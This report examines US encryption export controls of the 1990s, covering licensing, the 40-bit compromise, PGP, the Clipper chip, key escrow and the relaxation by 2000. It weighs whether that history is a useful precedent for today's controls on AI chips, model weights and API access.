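# US encryption export controls of the 1990s as a precedent for controlling advanced AI

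## What is being compared, and what would make it a useful precedent?

In the 1990s the United States required a government licence to export strong encryption, the software and hardware that scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. By 2000 the government had largely abandoned these controls. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of the chips that companies use to build artificial intelligence, and in June 2026 it used export law to cut off foreign access to two AI models. Critics of the newer controls often cite the older ones, usually to argue that the old controls failed and the new ones will too. Judging that argument requires some background, because encryption software, chips and questions typed to a chatbot pose very different problems for export control.

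### Encryption and keys

Encryption scrambles a readable message using a key, a long number written as a string of ones and zeros (bits). Anyone with the key can unscramble the message, but others must either find a flaw in the procedure or try one key after another until the message becomes readable, a method called brute force.

The procedure itself need not be secret. *When silicon got serious about security* (Zaaiman, 2026) traces open, mass-market encryption to the 1970s and gives the example of key exchange, a 1976 technique that lets two strangers agree on a shared secret over a public network. Each picks a private number, computes a public number from it and sends the public number to the other. Each then combines their own private number with the other's public number, and both get the same result. An eavesdropper sees only the two public numbers, and working out the secret from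 them is hopelessly slow if they are large enough. Anyone can read how this works and, with the skill, write a program that does it.

The security of an encrypted message depends mostly on the length of the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a machine that tests a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes. It would need a little over two years for a 56-bit key and about ten thousand billion billion years for a 128-bit key. On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through. Public-key systems such as RSA, where the attacker's task is to factor a very large number, need much longer keys for the same protection. Faster hardware steadily shortens these times. The design of the US Data Encryption Standard of 1977 held up well, but its 56-bit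 key was too short, and in 1998, as Zaaiman recounts, a custom-built machine named Deep Crack broke it by brute force.

An agency that intercepts foreign messages, such as the US National Security Agency, benefits when foreigners use short encryption keys. Most of the people whose traffic it collects use whatever encryption came with their software. The agency can break a 40-bit key with a few minutes of computing, but to read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, it has to steal the key or find a mistake in the program. Washington could hardly order foreigners to use short keys, but it could stop American companies from selling them software with long ones, and in the 1990s those companies sold much of the world's software. Part of the harm from such a policy falls on users, because a rival agency or a well-equipped thief can break short keys too.

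### What export law covers

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a foreign place or person. Officials can grant it, refuse it, or attach conditions about who may use the item and for what.

In the Commerce Department's export rules, "item" covers commodities, software and technology, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains. "Technology" here means technical information, such as how to make or operate a product. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that the rules also cover source code (the text of a program as a programmer writes it) and the electronic transmission of technical data that is not public. For example, an engineer may need a licence to email an unpublished design to a colleague abroad, but generally not to send that colleague a published textbook.

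US export law had some odd results when applied to encryption. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) recalls ordering a CD of OpenBSD, a free operating system, from Sri Lanka some 25 years ago, and a T-shirt with an encryption program's source code printed down the back. A programmer had written the code in Germany. Weeraman points out that the law would have classed it as a weapon if someone had written it in the United States.

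Technology can also be exported without leaving the country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The usual example, which Aditya Sinha gives in The New Indian Express, is showing controlled blueprints to a foreign engineer in your own office. The reasoning is that the person can take the knowledge abroad. How strictly to apply the rule is a policy choice. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, says in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because it worried about the effect on domestic business.

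This history involves two sets of export rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover the arms on its Munitions List. Most strong encryption was on that list until the end of 1996, alongside fighter aircraft and artillery. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. BIS's present authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

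An exporter of an item on the Munitions List generally needs a licence whatever the destination. Under the EAR, whether a licence is needed depends on the item, the country, the buyer and the intended use, so a company may need one to ship a product to China but not to Canada. Moving an item from the Munitions List to the EAR therefore tends to loosen control over it, even if officials still require a licence for some sales.

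Commerce can impose a licence requirement without a public rule by notifying a single company, in an "is-informed letter", that it needs a licence for particular items or customers. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, often as a first step towards a published restriction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government does not publish the letters.

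### Four things a government might restrict in AI

A modern AI model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, its developer feeds it large amounts of text or other data, and a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the model's output. Running the finished model to answer a question is called inference. Both training and inference take a lot of processing power, or compute. A government that wants to keep foreigners from having a powerful model can intervene at several points in this process.

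**AI chips** are the processors that supply the compute. They do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and a developer may need many thousands of them for one training run. In legal terms they are the most traditional of the four, because they are physical goods that a seller ships to a buyer. According to Mint's *AI in the grip of state control?*, the controls that began in 2022 aimed to deny rivals such as China the means to build advanced AI. An opinion article from Blaze Media, *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), describes a loophole in these controls, which is that a company barred from buying advanced chips can rent the same computing capability through the cloud.

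Training a model produces its **model weights**, which Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* describes as the numerical parameters that define how a model creates its output. In practice, they are a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model without paying for the training or getting the developer's permission. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) explains that the leading American companies keep their weights private, run the models on their own servers and sell access.

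**Open-weight models** are those whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Officials could forbid publication in advance, but they have no practical way to recall the copies afterwards. The leading US models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are available for download, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, so an American rule against publishing weights would not affect many of the most popular open models.

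**API access** lets people use a model remotely. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, defines an application programming interface as something that allows one piece of software to send requests to another and receive its outputs. A programmer in Bengaluru can send a question to a model running on servers in the United States and get an answer back, while the weights stay on those servers. The provider can log the exchange, decline to answer, or close the account, which leaves the customer with only the answers already received. But a competitor who collects enough answers can use them to train its own model and copy part of the original's ability, a process called distillation.

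The legal categories fit API access worst. Reddie notes that the weights of closed American models stay in the United States while people all over the world use the models' capabilities, so regulators and companies struggle to define what counts as an export. Hoefer suggests it could be the weights, the act of inference, or the capability itself. The EAR have settled rules for sending a file but were not designed for a continuously available service.

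### Three meanings of "precedent"

The comparison with encryption returned to public debate after the US Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June 2026. It directed Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including those on its own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. The government later eased the order. Sinha opens his article on the comparison with Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program from the 1990s. MIT Press printed its source code as a book in 1995 because an American could lawfully mail a book abroad but could not email the same code. Sinha thinks the new order goes further than the old rules did because it restricts a sentence generated in answer to a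 question. Weeraman sees the same doctrine in both periods.

People who call the encryption controls a precedent may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to another.

People who cite this precedent may be predicting that controls on AI will fail, or succeed, as controls on encryption did. A sponsored post published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, makes the pessimistic case bluntly, arguing that nobody can impose export controls on mathematics when researchers publish their work and competitors can rebuild the capability. Weeraman gives a more specific reason. Strong encryption was already on sale abroad, so the controls bound only American vendors and their overseas customers. Trade lawyers call this foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable product from suppliers outside the controls.

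The prediction that AI controls will fail as the encryption controls did rests on several factual claims. The first is that the encryption controls failed, which depends on their purpose. If they were meant to keep strong encryption out of foreign hands permanently, the retreat of 2000 shows that they failed. If they were meant to give interception agencies a few more years of readable traffic, the answer depends on what people abroad were actually using in those years. The prediction also requires knowing why the controls failed and showing that the same cause applies to AI. A single case cannot establish a failure rate, so the prediction has to rest on this causal explanation. It may also differ for chips, model weights and API access.

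Lawyers use "precedent" more narrowly, to mean a court ruling that later courts must follow or may find persuasive. Programmers challenged the encryption rules under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, and the question now is how far those cases limit what the government may do about AI. Accounts of what the courts decided conflict. Zaaiman writes that governments lost because the code was deemed speech. Hoefer concludes nearly the opposite, that it was clear after the encryption suits that governments can control intangible code. The best-known opinion, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, has no legal force because the court withdrew it before the parties settled, as an account in Lawfare explains, though other courts have cited it widely.

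How this applies to AI is also unsettled. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, while Vagle calls the status of weights unclear. The legal question is separate from whether controls work, since a court can uphold an ineffective restriction or strike down an effective one.

Hoefer also has in mind a looser kind of legal precedent. If Commerce acts by private letter in one case and then another, its past actions start to function as a rule that it never proposed publicly or opened to comment. In this sense, the June order is itself the precedent, regardless of what happened in the 1990s.

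Finally, the old controls may hold lessons in design, things to copy or avoid. This claim requires the least resemblance between the two technologies, because a lesson can carry over if they share a single relevant feature. For example, a rule that frees encryption up to a certain key length and restricts it above that length becomes outdated as computers get faster. An official writing a performance limit for AI chips can learn from this without taking a view on whether AI controls are bound to fail. The history of encryption controls can also help to test proposals about what should need a licence. The Blaze Media article proposes a sliding scale, in which the case for a licence gets stronger the more a transaction hands over lasting capability, as a transfer of weights does, and weaker the more it resembles ordinary use of a monitored service. Testing this against the history requires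 looking at how particular rules worked and how exporters and foreign buyers responded.

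## How did the encryption controls work, and why were they relaxed?

Until 1983, an American company needed an individual licence from the State Department for every export of a product that could encrypt. Over the next 17 years, officials added exceptions to this rule until they covered nearly everything. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives the fullest account of the system, as it stood in the mid-1990s. Congress commissioned the study from the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies.

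After speaking to senior officials, the study committee concluded that the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad and to give the government a way to monitor and influence the industry. Intelligence officials accepted that interception would eventually get harder whatever they did. In the meantime, a company that wanted a licence had to explain its product in detail, so officials learned what was about to reach the market and companies learned which designs would be approved.

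### Licensing under the Munitions List

A company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad applied for a licence from the State Department's Office of Defense Trade Controls, and the National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the product. A licence generally covered a particular foreign recipient and a stated use. The exporter had to write conditions, such as a ban on resale, into the sales contract and risked prosecution if it made no reasonable effort to enforce them.

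Companies could also ask the State Department to rule that a product belonged on the Commerce Department's list instead. The National Research Council's comparison of the two lists shows why they would want this.

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as a high risk of diversion to a banned country |
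| Comparable foreign products | Officials could ignore them | Officials had to consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Periodic review of listed items | No | Yes |

The biggest practical difference was that the government reviewed a product on the Commerce list only once. After that, the company could usually sell it without asking again.

By 1996 the controls were already looser for some products and buyers. Products built only for banking transactions could use keys of any length, because officials wanted to protect the world's financial system and because banks were the main customers for encryption when officials made the exception. Products that only checked who had sent a message, or whether anyone had altered it, also fell under the Commerce Department, since they hid nothing from an eavesdropper. The State Department generally let American-controlled companies use strong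 encryption in their own foreign offices.

This last practice appeared nowhere in the regulations, and exporters often could not tell in advance whether a buyer counted as American-controlled. The committee heard about a break-in at a multinational company's customer support office in China, where Chinese nationals apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard to install because a Chinese company owned the site.

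The rules on people were just as inconsistent. A foreign student at an American university could study any encryption source code, but a software company broke the law if it hired a foreign national to help write such code. Officials also claimed control over products that contained no encryption but had a socket where a user could plug it in. The regulations did not mention sockets, but companies reluctantly complied.

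### The 40-bit compromise

In 1992 the government reached an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, that let mass-market software with 40-bit keys move to the Commerce list. The software had to use one of two encryption methods, RC2 or RC4, and prevent users from lengthening the keys. Any public-key method it used to exchange those keys was limited to 512 bits. To check a product, the State Department sent the company test data and a random key. The company encrypted the data and sent back the result. If it matched the known answer, the product qualified.

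The State Department published these conditions in a newsletter rather than in the Federal Register, the official journal for US regulations, so it could change them without inviting public comment. The committee looked for analysis behind the 40-bit figure and found none. It thought the number was most likely a political compromise. By 1995, people outside government were breaking keys of that length.

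The agreement produced two grades of American software. In the United States and Canada, Netscape sold a boxed version of its Navigator web browser that supported 128-bit keys. The version it offered for download had much weaker encryption, because people abroad could download it too. Most American users chose the download because it was more convenient, so they got export-grade encryption even though no law limited what they could use within the United States.

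Many companies never made a version with strong encryption. Writing one cost relatively little, but marketing and supporting two versions of a product was expensive, and American vendors made about half their sales abroad. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. Domestic customers could replace it with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many would not. The export controls therefore weakened encryption inside the United States, where the government had no power to restrict it directly.

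Some of the weak code remained in use after the controls were relaxed. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history written to argue against new limits on encryption, describes an attack that researchers discovered in 2015. An attacker could force a vulnerable browser to fall back on a 1990s-era 512-bit export key, break it within hours and steal the user's passwords.

### PGP and the printed book

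These rules suited companies that had products to sell and lawyers to fill in the forms, but they were a poor fit for free software. In 1991 the computer scientist Phil Zimmermann released PGP, which let ordinary people encrypt their email and files. It was uploaded only to sites in the United States, but people abroad soon had copies, and from 1993 to 1996 the Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for possible export violations. The investigation raised the question of whether posting a program on an American site counts as exporting it if a foreigner downloads it.

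The export rules treated printed code differently from code on a disk. According to *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019), the Justice Department had concluded by 1980 that applying the arms export rules to publications was unconstitutional. When the engineer Phil Karn asked the State Department in 1994 about a book on cryptography and a disk with the same code, it told him that he could export the book freely but that the disk was strictly controlled. The MIT Press book of PGP's code relied on the same distinction, since anyone abroad could scan or retype the pages and rebuild the program.

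Officials treated source code more strictly than finished programs. When they moved a product to the Commerce list, they usually moved only the compiled version, which is hard to modify, and left the source code on the Munitions List. This makes sense if the aim was to limit key length, since a programmer with the source code can often lengthen the key by editing a few lines.

The uncertainty also deterred people from publishing things that the rules probably allowed. Kerberos checks the identity of computer users, a purpose that qualified for easier treatment. But it could also encrypt messages, so most sites that distributed it removed all the encryption code, including the parts that checked identities. The National Research Council's committee knew of nobody who had asked for a formal ruling on a version that only checked identities. John Gilmore of the Electronic Frontier Foundation,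 a digital rights group, thought this vagueness helped the government. In an interview that Kehl and colleagues quote, he said that people who had the right to export held back because they were afraid they didn't have it.

### The Clipper chip and key escrow

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, a microchip that would give the public strong encryption for telephone calls while still letting the government decrypt them. The chip used an algorithm called Skipjack, which the NSA had selected and kept secret. Each chip had its own key, and the government would hold a copy, an arrangement called key escrow.

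Officials planned to split every copy of a key in two to make abuse harder. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology would hold one part and the Treasury the other. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap would collect both parts and combine them. Each encrypted call would carry a block of data, the Law Enforcement Access Field, that investigators could use to find the right key.

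Clipper was voluntary, but the government promised to buy a huge number of Clipper devices and hoped other buyers would follow. When the institute asked for public comments, only two of the 320 it received were favourable. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key encryption, pointed out that escrow brought back the need to trust a third party with your key, which his invention had removed. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose a code to which the government held the keys.

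Accounts differ on whether industry supported Clipper. Foley writes that industry leaders supported it and agreed to make or sell compatible products, because the government could safely relax export rules if it held the keys. Kehl and colleagues report that 26 large computer companies criticised the plan through their trade association within weeks. Both accounts may be right, since a company could dislike the plan and still want the sales. AT&T was in the group that criticised the plan, but it had also agreed to put the chip in its new encrypted phone.

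In mid-1994 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the design of the Clipper chip. A user could get around the law enforcement access field with a brute-force attack and keep the strong encryption, so a determined criminal could use Clipper to avoid the surveillance it was designed to allow. The government had already adopted the technology as a federal standard, but it never caught on.

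Officials then tried to get the same result from software companies by offering export permission in return. In August 1995 they proposed moving software with keys of up to 64 bits to the Commerce list, provided a government-approved agent held the keys. The administration had said it opposed any ban on encryption at home, so export licences were among the few things it had to bargain with. From then on, the export controls also served to promote key escrow, and the two policies became hard to separate.

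### What the National Research Council recommended

The council released its study on 30 May 1996. Congress had ordered it in the 1994 defense authorization bill, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996). Thirteen of the committee's 16 members had security clearances, and they concluded that the public could debate encryption policy sensibly without classified material. This weakened officials' common argument that critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets.

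The committee thought that widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run because governments cannot stop knowledge from crossing borders. But it also thought that the controls had slowed the spread of encryption somewhat, and that the government could still influence how it happened. Its central recommendation was that export controls "should be progressively relaxed but not eliminated". Keeping some of them would "buy time" for the agencies to adjust and let the government see the effects of each relaxation before making another.

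The committee recommended that companies be able to easily export products that used the Data Encryption Standard (DES) with 56-bit keys. It admitted that the agencies would lose some intelligence as a result, but argued that foreign customers who found 40-bit keys too weak would otherwise buy even stronger encryption from foreign suppliers, which would be worse for American interception. Exporters would also have to give the government their technical specifications, including source code if necessary, under a promise of confidentiality.

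The committee expected DES to be good enough for most commercial purposes for another ten years, but the Deep Crack machine broke it two years later. The committee had also recommended that officials raise the limit periodically as computers improved. The 1992 agreement had no provision for such increases.

Products with encryption stronger than 56 bits would go to a list of approved companies, including some foreign ones. These companies would agree to give law enforcement readable copies of their messages on lawful request, but they could keep their own keys or choose who held them. The committee also wanted officials to presume that they would grant a licence. It suggested that, once the NSA had approved an application, the licence should be issued automatically unless the State Department refused it within 14 days.

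The National Research Council was much less keen on key escrow than the administration. It recommended that the government try escrow in its own offices and stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else. Nobody had run such a system on a large scale, nobody knew whether customers would want it, and the people with the most to hide could easily evade it. The committee opposed any ban on encryption within the United States, but suggested that Congress consider extra penalties for using encryption to commit federal crimes. It also wanted the government to help the agencies develop new technical skills.

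### The move to Commerce in 1996

On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that most commercial encryption would leave the Munitions List. For a transitional period, companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted plans for key recovery, officials' new term for arrangements that let someone other than the user retrieve a key. The interim rule that followed in the Federal Register (1996) described the plan as a way to make it easier for Americans to use stronger encryption.

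Gore called his initiative "broadly consistent" with the council's advice. It matched the council's recommended key length of 56 bits, but the council had not made 56-bit exports conditional on escrow and had specifically advised against pushing escrow on the market.

President Clinton ordered the transfer on 15 November. His memorandum to the agencies, the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), gives as reasons the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and the importance of the encryption market to the American economy. The State Department carried out its part on 30 December, when its *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) removed all encryption from the Munitions List except products designed or adapted for military use.

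Commerce now regulated encryption exports, as companies had wanted for years, but Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), or Executive Order 13026, removed much of the benefit. Clinton determined that exports could harm national security "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" from foreign suppliers. Commerce could still consider foreign products, but it no longer had to. He added that the government could not argue about foreign availability in court without exposing classified information.

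The order also gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a vote on the committees that reviewed encryption exports. This gave law enforcement a formal say in a system originally meant to serve foreign intelligence. At first, officials would still review exports case by case. The new rule required a licence to export certain encryption products to any country except Canada, according to *Encryption Items Transferred from the U.S. Munitions List* (1997), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

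The Zimmermann investigation had raised the question of whether posting encryption software on the internet counted as exporting it. Under Clinton's memorandum, it did, unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. The memorandum also classed source code as a product rather than as technical information, on the grounds that the government was controlling the code because of its function, not the information it conveyed. Karn and other programmers were by then challenging the rules under the First Amendment, and this wording looks like an attempt to answer their challenges.

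A Federal Register (1996) rule of 13 December kept software with built-in key escrow under export control even when it was publicly available, and excluded it from the easier treatment for mass-market products. In *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, criticized the whole package. It objected that international communications would stay vulnerable because the dominant manufacturers were American and still had to obey the export limits. It also warned that key recovery would create a global surveillance system with no privacy safeguards.

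### The retreat, 1997 to 2000

Key recovery needed foreign support, because if other countries allowed encryption without it, customers who did not want the US government to have access could buy there instead. In early 1997 the United States asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, to endorse key recovery, but it declined. Later that year the European Commission rejected the idea as bad for privacy and economic growth, and probably useless. A group of leading cryptographers, including Blaze and Diffie, also studied the proposals and concluded that a system large enough to satisfy law enforcement would be enormously complex, more expensive for users and less secure than encryption without key recovery.

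In September 1998 Gore dropped the condition, letting companies export 56-bit products without a licence or any plan for key recovery. He also eased the limits on stronger encryption for uses such as banking and health records. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, a forerunner of today's BIS, issued a new interim rule, *Encryption Items* (1998), on 31 December.

That same month, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on common terms for encryption exports. The arrangement is a group of countries, including the United States, that coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Common terms can make it harder for a customer refused by one country to buy from another, which had been a persistent problem for American policy. But each government issues its own licences and so decides how strictly to apply the terms to its exporters, and the agreement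 does not cover suppliers in countries that have not joined.

The United States kept relaxing its controls. In August 1999 an advisory subcommittee of the President's Export Council recommended raising the key-length limit for mass-market products to 128 bits, which had become the standard for online commerce. On 16 September the White House went further, announcing that it would remove nearly all restrictions on retail encryption of any key length.

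In January 2000, the final rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), let companies export any encryption product to individuals, businesses and other non-government users. They could also export retail products to governments. The rule also allowed the export of publicly available source code, which, as Kehl and colleagues note, ended years of legal uncertainty for programs like PGP.

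Encryption exports were still regulated, though. The rule kept encryption items on the Commerce list and relaxed the controls largely through licence exceptions, which are standing permissions with conditions attached. Some items had to go through a government review, and exporters kept certain duties to notify officials or report their sales. Sales to embargoed countries remained banned. Companies still needed a licence to sell specialised, non-retail encryption to foreign governments, and military encryption had stayed on the Munitions List throughout. The government gave up trying to keep strong encryption from the general public abroad, but it continued to collect a good deal of information about who was selling what, which had been one of the two original purposes of the controls.

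### Why did the government give in?

No single cause explains every step in relaxing the controls. The needs of online commerce best explain which products officials freed from the controls first, and pressure from Congress best explains why they had to keep relaxing the controls after that. The other explanations have some merit, but each leaves more unexplained.

Weeraman argued that the controls were relaxed because strong encryption was already on sale abroad. Foreign companies could build their own versions of American designs such as DES because the designs were public. But in 1996 the National Research Council found that very few foreign vendors offered encryption inside general-purpose software, where most people would use it. Clinton's order that November disregarded foreign availability, and the controls lasted another three years.

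Foreign competition mattered more as a threat. If customers abroad switched to foreign software, American companies would lose sales and the NSA would lose its inside knowledge of the products its targets used. So even people who cared only about intelligence had a reason to relax the limits somewhat. The threat became more credible over time, as the number of foreign suppliers counted in surveys grew and industry groups produced alarming estimates of lost sales.

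Many members of Congress were receptive to those estimates. In March 1996 Representative Bob Goodlatte introduced the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have lifted most of the export restrictions and blocked mandatory key escrow. Senator Conrad Burns sponsored a similar bill, Pro-CODE. The SAFE Act eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, a clear majority. Gore was already saying in October 1996 that his plan met many of the pending bills' objectives.

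The administration had good reason to act before Congress did. By changing the regulations itself, it could keep the parts it cared about most, such as the limits on sales to foreign governments, and could tighten the rules again later, while a statute would have prevented both. This motive is hard to prove, and the timing of the last step surprised even the people who had campaigned for it. But the clearest source of pressure on the administration in 1999 was a House majority on record against the policy.

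The lawsuits probably played a smaller part. A judge dismissed Karn's claims in 1996, while the challenges by Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger took much longer. The three cases produced mixed rulings, and no court forced the government to abandon the controls as a whole. Litigation better explains why the 2000 rule freed public source code. The government had spent years defending its power to license the publication of code, and that power mattered less to companies selling finished products than to programmers.

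Online commerce also weakened the case for the controls. When banks were the main customers for strong encryption, officials could exempt them and restrict everyone else. The National Research Council predicted in 1996 that this would not last, because shops, manufacturers and their customers would soon all be sending payments over the internet. The government relaxed the controls first for banks, then for electronic commerce and health records, and then for retail products generally. Each exemption made the remaining limits harder to defend. For example, it was hard to justify allowing a hospital abroad to have 128-bit encryption but not its patients. Weak encryption helped the NSA, but it also put Americans at risk once they were typing their credit card numbers into websites.

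The intelligence agencies may also have needed the controls less by 2000, having had several years of the delay they wanted. Foley writes that the NSA later gave up lobbying for regulation and turned to covert technical methods, which Edward Snowden's leaks made public in 2013. On this view, the government relaxed the controls because they had served their purpose. But the New York Times reported in September 1999 that the White House had acted against pressure from the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies, so even if the agencies had adapted, they evidently still objected. Their new methods may have made the loss easier to accept, but politicians with other concerns to weigh made the decision.

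## Did the encryption controls achieve their purpose?

Opponents of the encryption controls made two complaints that seem to contradict each other. *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a report from GILC, a coalition of civil liberties groups, called export controls "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption". At about the same time, Henry Wolfe argued in a paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that the controls were futile because strong encryption products were readily available overseas.

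The export controls did very little to stop a major power, or anyone else who badly wanted strong encryption, from getting it. They did much more to keep it out of the ordinary software that everyone else used. They also gave the intelligence agencies a few extra years to adapt, though it is less clear that the agencies used those years well. Nobody outside government can say how much intelligence the controls preserved, because the agencies keep what they read and learned secret.

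### Hostile states and other determined users

*Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of the National Research Council's encryption study, described the ultimate goal as keeping strong encryption away from people US agencies might want to spy on. It conceded that some of these people already had encryption that was unbreakable for all practical purposes. Major powers, including the United States, tend to use their own ciphers, and limits on what American companies can sell don't affect them.

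Smaller states often have to buy their encryption. For decades after the Second World War, only a few companies made the equipment, and their best customers were governments, according to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). American export controls could not reach foreign suppliers such as the Swiss company Crypto AG, so US intelligence agencies needed another way to read what those suppliers' customers encrypted. Daniel Bernstein, the mathematician who sued over the controls, recalls in *The sins of the 90s* (2024), on the cr.yp.to blog, that the NSA and the CIA secretly bought Crypto AG in 1970 and sabotaged the encryption it sold. So even if the agencies could read much of smaller governments' traffic, the export controls may have contributed little to that.

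Determined individuals could get strong encryption too. The National Research Council's committee thought hundreds of thousands of people probably had the skill to download it from the internet, and others could use pirated American software. According to Kehl and colleagues, Alan Davidson of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Congress that criminals, terrorists and rogue governments had access to the strongest encryption, while law-abiding people still could not get it in mass-market products.

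Davidson was right about access, but many surveillance targets never bothered to install stronger encryption than what came with their computers. Whether the controls succeeded therefore depended mainly on the encryption in ordinary products.

### Ordinary products

Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau judge that export control proved "remarkably effective in diminishing the use of cryptography", both abroad and in the United States. This is some of the best testimony that the controls worked, because it comes from people who disliked them. Diffie had argued publicly against key escrow, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, an American computer company.

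They trace this success to an earlier failure. When academics began publishing work on encryption in the 1970s, the government sought legal control over their research, similar to the control the Department of Energy claimed over nuclear research. The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend restraints on publication, but the committee proposed only that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for its opinion. Officials soon realised that even if they couldn't control knowledge of encryption, they could still control what companies built into their products.

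This worked because encryption is a supporting feature. Hardly anyone buys a computer system for its security, and Diffie and Landau point out that designers need to build security in from the start for it to work well. A competent programmer in Helsinki could write an encryption program, but ordinary users would have had to install it separately or give up their American browser or operating system. In 1996 the National Research Council cited a finding that over half of world sales in information technology came from the United States. The Commerce Department and the NSA had looked for foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption and found none.

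Bernstein writes that in the late 1990s, 95% of connections using SSL, the protocol that protected web shopping, were limited to 512-bit RSA keys, the export-grade size. He doesn't explain how anyone measured this, and a high figure suits his argument. But the figure is consistent with the committee's observation that most Americans downloaded the export version of Netscape's browser.

The controls may not deserve the credit, mainly because few people used encryption anywhere. The committee noted that encryption was not widely used even in the United States, although Americans could legally use any strength. It attributed this to some combination of the export controls and a general lack of interest in security.

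The controls had weakened American products too, so the United States is not a clean comparison group here. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the Clinton administration intended the controls to influence what was available at home.

Encryption spread slowly after the controls were lifted in 2000, which suggests that they had not been the main obstacle. Bernstein cites reports from 2010 that connections to Facebook, which then had half a billion users, weren't encrypted. Diffie and Landau describe the encrypted share of the world's communications as still minuscule at the turn of the century, and blame technical difficulty and weak commercial incentives as well as politics. The controls probably blocked much of the strong encryption that companies would otherwise have shipped in the 1990s, but companies would have shipped less of it than campaigners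 imagined.

The government's official assessment is weak evidence of whether the controls worked. The Commerce Department had to assess its controls in an annual report to Congress, and the chapter *Encryption*, from early 1999, records the Secretary's determination that the encryption controls achieved their intended purpose. It defines that purpose as restricting the export of encryption where exports would harm American interests, a standard almost any export control would meet. The chapter offers no evidence about what encryption foreigners were using or what the agencies could read.

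### How weak were the weak products?

By the mid-1990s amateurs could break a 40-bit key. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French institute INRIA, decrypted an order form that someone had sent through Netscape's secure mode and posted as a challenge. He found the key in eight days using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, after trying slightly more than half the possible keys. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second, so it would have needed 15 days to try them all.

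Diffie and Landau write that in 1992 a personal computer could already have broken a 40-bit key in about a month. That estimate looks optimistic given how many machines Doligez needed three years later, though the time depends on the cipher as well as the key length.

Deep Crack, the machine the Electronic Frontier Foundation built in 1998 to break DES, was about 100,000 times faster than the student's computer. Its speed is usually given as roughly 90 billion keys a second, which is fast enough to try every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. The table gives the time to try every key at each speed, ignoring differences between ciphers.

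| Key length | Possible keys | At 830,000 keys a second (1996) | At 90 billion keys a second (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 15 days | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2,750 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 700,000 years | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²⁵ years | 10²⁰ years |

Deep Crack won its best-known contest in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the possible keys. JCP, a British software company, soon told customers that amateurs had broken an American export-strength key in 56 hours.

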